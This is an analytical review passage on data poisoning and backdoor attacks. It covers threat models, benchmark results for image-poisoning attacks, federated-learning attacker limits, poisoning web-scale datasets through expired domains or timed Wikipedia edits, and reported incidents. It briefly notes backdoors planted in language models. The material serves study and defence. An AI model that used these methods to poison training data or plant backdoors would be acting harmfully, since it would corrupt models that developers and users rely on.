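### What labels, test inputs and repeated access add

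Control of labels usually makes an attack easier. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than those with changed labels. But being unable to change labels matters less if nobody looks at the examples. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies collections of captioned pictures in which an attacker can replace a picture but not its caption. An attacker who wants a plane labelled "frog" can find a picture whose caption already says "frog" and replace it with a picture of a plane, which produces the same mislabelled example as changing the plane's caption.

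An attacker who doesn't control test inputs has to predict them. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) used feature collision to make poison that would cause a network to misclassify one particular picture. The attack worked 92% of the time on that picture but only 7% on its mirror image. A backdoor attacker avoids this problem by adding the trigger to whatever input arrives. In the same tests, backdoors worked better with larger patches, which people are more likely to notice.

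An attacker who can see the model at each training step can fit new poison to it each time. Bouaziz and colleagues allowed this so that they could compare poisoned data with false gradients on equal terms. Few people who only supply data can see the model while it trains. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that a phone in federated learning uses one model to make predictions and trains another. A user who feeds the phone false data can query only the first model. Someone who breaks into the phone's software can see the second model, but can then also send false updates directly, which is a stronger attack.

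In federated learning, repeated access also keeps a backdoor from fading. Vassilev and colleagues report that a backdoor lasts longer without repeated access if the attacker plants it in the parameters the model uses least.

### Why percentages cannot be ranked

The figures in this table look comparable but are shares of different things.

| Percentage | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00016% | tokens in a language model's training text | gibberish after a trigger |
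| 1% | emails | a spam filter that most users would give up |
| 1% | pictures in CIFAR-10 | one chosen picture misclassified |
| 10% | participants in federated learning | a gap in approval rates 7 points wider |
| 100% | genuine examples of one group | 62 points more errors in that group |
| 129% | clean pictures | enough, by estimate, to steer a ResNet-18 to a target model |

Matching every member of a group with a poisoned example took only 0.7% of the training set, because the groups averaged 181 members and the set had 25,000 examples. As a percentage of the group, the same number of poisoned examples is 100%, which makes the attack seem a hundred times harder than the attack on a single picture. Attackers also differ in how many wrong answers they need, from a single one to thousands.

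The most useful way to measure the amount of poison depends on which clean examples counteract it. For a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples matters most. For an attack on a group, what matters most is the ratio of poisoned examples to the group's genuine members. For an attack meant to produce a particular target model, it is the ratio of poisoned examples to all the clean data.

Comparing attacks by the percentage of data poisoned can mislead, even when the attacks have the same goal. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poison at 1% while they changed the size of the training set. Success rates followed no consistent trend, and which of two attacks looked better depended on the size of the dataset.

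The same percentage can also cost very different amounts. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At their price of about $25 each, the phones alone would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would still have to alter the software on all of them. Renting phones that someone else has already hacked might cost less, but the attacker would have to keep them from being noticed.

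### Image poisoning under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated four attacks much as the original researchers had tested them, with 100 trials each.

- Feature collision worked 92% of the time.
- Convex polytope, which works much like the bullseye polytope, succeeded 88% of the time.
- The clean-label backdoor makes each original image harder to recognise and then adds a patch. It worked 86% of the time.
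- The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poison images that show no patch but have the features of images with one. It worked 69% of the time.

They then changed one condition at a time. When the victim randomly shifted and flipped its training images, as most developers do, the success rates of the two attacks on single pictures fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope. The success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor fell to 18% against a ResNet-18. When the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's, all three attacks fell below 20%.

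Some of the original tests were also easier than they seemed. Three of the attacks were meant for victims who fine-tune a pretrained network, but the researchers had tested them with the same images for pretraining and fine-tuning. When the images differed, every attack except convex polytope did worse. Some of the "clean" poison also would not have passed inspection. In one example, feature collision made a cat unrecognisable.

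Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a benchmark to compare attacks fairly, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. They added two newer attacks, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Attack | Fine-tuning, network known | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
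| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Knowledge of the network made the largest difference to bullseye polytope, whose success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% without it. Gradient matching's 26% in the benchmark is an average over three network designs, only one of which the attacker knew. Geiping and colleagues had earlier reached 90% with gradient matching on a ResNet-18, also with 500 poisoned images, but their attacker knew the design of the victim's network and could change each pixel by twice as much as the benchmark allowed.

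Both attackers had to leave the labels alone and keep the poisoned images close to the originals, so the low figures for backdoors don't show that backdoors are weak in general. An attacker who can stamp a visible square on pictures and change their labels has a much easier task.

The ranking also changed with the data. On TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset, bullseye polytope worked 44% of the time against a network trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching. But that gap is only three successes in 25 trials.

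Later experiments support several of these findings. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that the success of gradient matching varies greatly between targets, and Lu and colleagues found that two older indiscriminate attacks weakened on larger training sets even when the share of poisoned data stayed the same. The 250-document experiment confirmed for one kind of backdoor that a percentage is a poor measure of the attacker's budget. But the benchmark's low success rates don't hold for language models. In 2026, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that still worked after every stage of an agent's training.

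### How many participants an attacker could hold

Most research on untargeted attacks in federated learning assumes that the attacker controls 20 to 50% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic when the participants are phones. They think an attacker could realistically feed false data to at most 0.1% of the phones, or break into at most 0.01% of them to send false updates. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of hacked phones.

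They tested attacks at those limits on a server that uses plain averaging. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Data | No attack | False data, 0.1% of participants | False updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call averaging "highly robust" based on these results, but that description fits the results for false data better than those for false updates, because losing 9 or 10 points of accuracy to one participant in 10,000 is serious. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST. In its detailed results, false updates lowered accuracy by about 2 points and false data by about 5. The CIFAR-10 figure must rest on some further assumption, because the standard setup had 1,000 participants, and 0.01%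 of those is a tenth of a participant.

They explain the small losses by how the server picks participants. FEMNIST had 34,000 simulated participants, so 0.01% is about three attackers. If the server picks 50 participants per round, each round has about a 0.5% chance of including an attacker, so most rounds are clean. But the chance of picking an attacker at least once over the 500 rounds of training is about 92%, and a single malicious update can be large enough to stop all further learning.

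The reported losses can still be small because Shejwalkar and colleagues measure the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. A model that trained well for 300 rounds and then collapsed would count as almost unharmed. An owner who saves earlier versions could go back to the best one, but would have to notice the collapse and would lose any later progress.

A large system would also pick an attacker more often. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention servers that use up to 5,000 participants per round. If 0.01% of participants were malicious, a server using 5,000 per round would pick at least one attacker in 39% of rounds. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one participant can control an average, assuming the server includes that participant's update. The results of Shejwalkar and colleagues don't contradict this proof, because they mostly reflect how rarely the server picks an attacker.

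The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most about 1 point at the realistic limits. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and false updates from 0.1% of participants, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5% with clipping. Clipping takes hardly more computation than averaging. Capping how much data each participant may use also made false data nearly harmless.

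These limits do not apply to ten banks that train a model together, since one dishonest bank is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates impractical in such groups because the members sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and risk prosecution. No experiment tested this argument, but they did test false data from the banks' customers, which had no effect even with plain averaging.

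The results also cover only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite strong defences, although it hardly lowers a model's general accuracy. The fairness attacks by Kasyap and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used 10 to 50% of participants, so their results apply to small groups of organisations rather than millions of phones.

Later work partly supports this. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attacks on a shared model's general accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of participants. Bouaziz and colleagues dispute the idea that false data can do only limited harm, but their attacker sees the model's parameters at every step. Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out such access for an attacker who supplies only data.

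### Access to data from the web

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to do this to datasets collected from the web.

Some collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses, and every later download will contain them. The developer usually can't tell, because few collections came with hashes of the original pictures.

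Other collections are copied on a regular schedule from a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors reverse most vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy permanently. This attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes, whereas the owner of a domain controls it for as long as they keep paying for it.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains hosting images in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. They excluded domains held by resellers, which are often expensive. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

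These percentages measure the share of pictures an attacker controls, not the damage to a model. Some targeted attacks use percentages in this range, such as the 0.05% of ImageNet that Geiping and colleagues altered, and simple backdoors may need less. Steering a neural network to a chosen target model takes far more. An attacker with this kind of access also has to finalize the poison before the developer downloads it, so they can't adapt it during training.

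The figures predate the response of the collections' maintainers. Six of the ten collections now provide hashes, and Carlini and colleagues supplied a change that lets the most popular download program check them. Developers who check hashes lose some harmless data, because the check also rejects pictures that have only been resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommend copying pages in a random order, or waiting so that editors can reverse false edits first.

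Attackers may also reach data that a system collects while it runs. Vassilev and colleagues describe software that monitors industrial equipment for attacks and retrains on the equipment's sensor readings. An attacker can feed the software false readings during training so that it later mistakes a real attack for normal operation.

### How good is the evidence from real incidents?

In a survey of 28 organisations, companies feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. But Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. The best-known incidents involve systems that learn from their users.

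Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 and designed it to learn from conversations. Users got it to produce offensive statements. Cinà and colleagues present this as poisoning in practice, citing a newspaper report. If the conversations did change the model, the users controlled training examples and had repeated access to the model. The closest goal is a slant that needs no trigger. There is good evidence that Tay made the statements, but much less evidence that poisoned training caused them. A chatbot can also repeat what a user has just typed without any change to its parameters.

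Cinà and colleagues also mention extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens labelled as Jewish baby strollers, so that Google's image search would show them. This resembles a targeted attack because the group wanted a wrong answer to one query. But a search engine that only matches words to captions would show the same pictures without learning anything from them.

Spammers have reportedly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate. They would control labels, and if they mainly wanted their own messages to get through, their goal would be to make the filter fail on one group of inputs. Attackers have also reportedly uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and labels them with antivirus software. They would control examples but not labels, and their goal would again be errors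 on one group, in this case a family of malware. These reports are evidence that people try to poison models, but judging the damage would require the models' error rates before and after.

Some people poison data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who publish false or corrupted material, hoping future models will learn from it. It also describes artists who use Nightshade, a program that makes pictures harder for AI systems to learn from by changing them in ways people barely notice. An artist who only wants to keep a model from learning from their own pictures has the same aim as someone who publishes unlearnable examples. An artist who wants a model to draw the wrong thing when asked for a dog is attacking a group of inputs. A protester who wants to make the whole model useless has an indiscriminate goal.

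Protesters with an indiscriminate goal face the hardest task, because general damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, and they control a tiny share of the web. According to TechRadar, companies also filter their data, but hospitals and banks may be more exposed because they often train on narrower datasets with fewer checks. A thousand corrupted pages would make up a larger share of such a dataset, but only if the hospital or bank collected them.

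The Poison Fountain project is a documented attempt of this kind. Its organisers openly state their goal, but neither Landymore nor TechRadar reports a measured effect on any deployed model.
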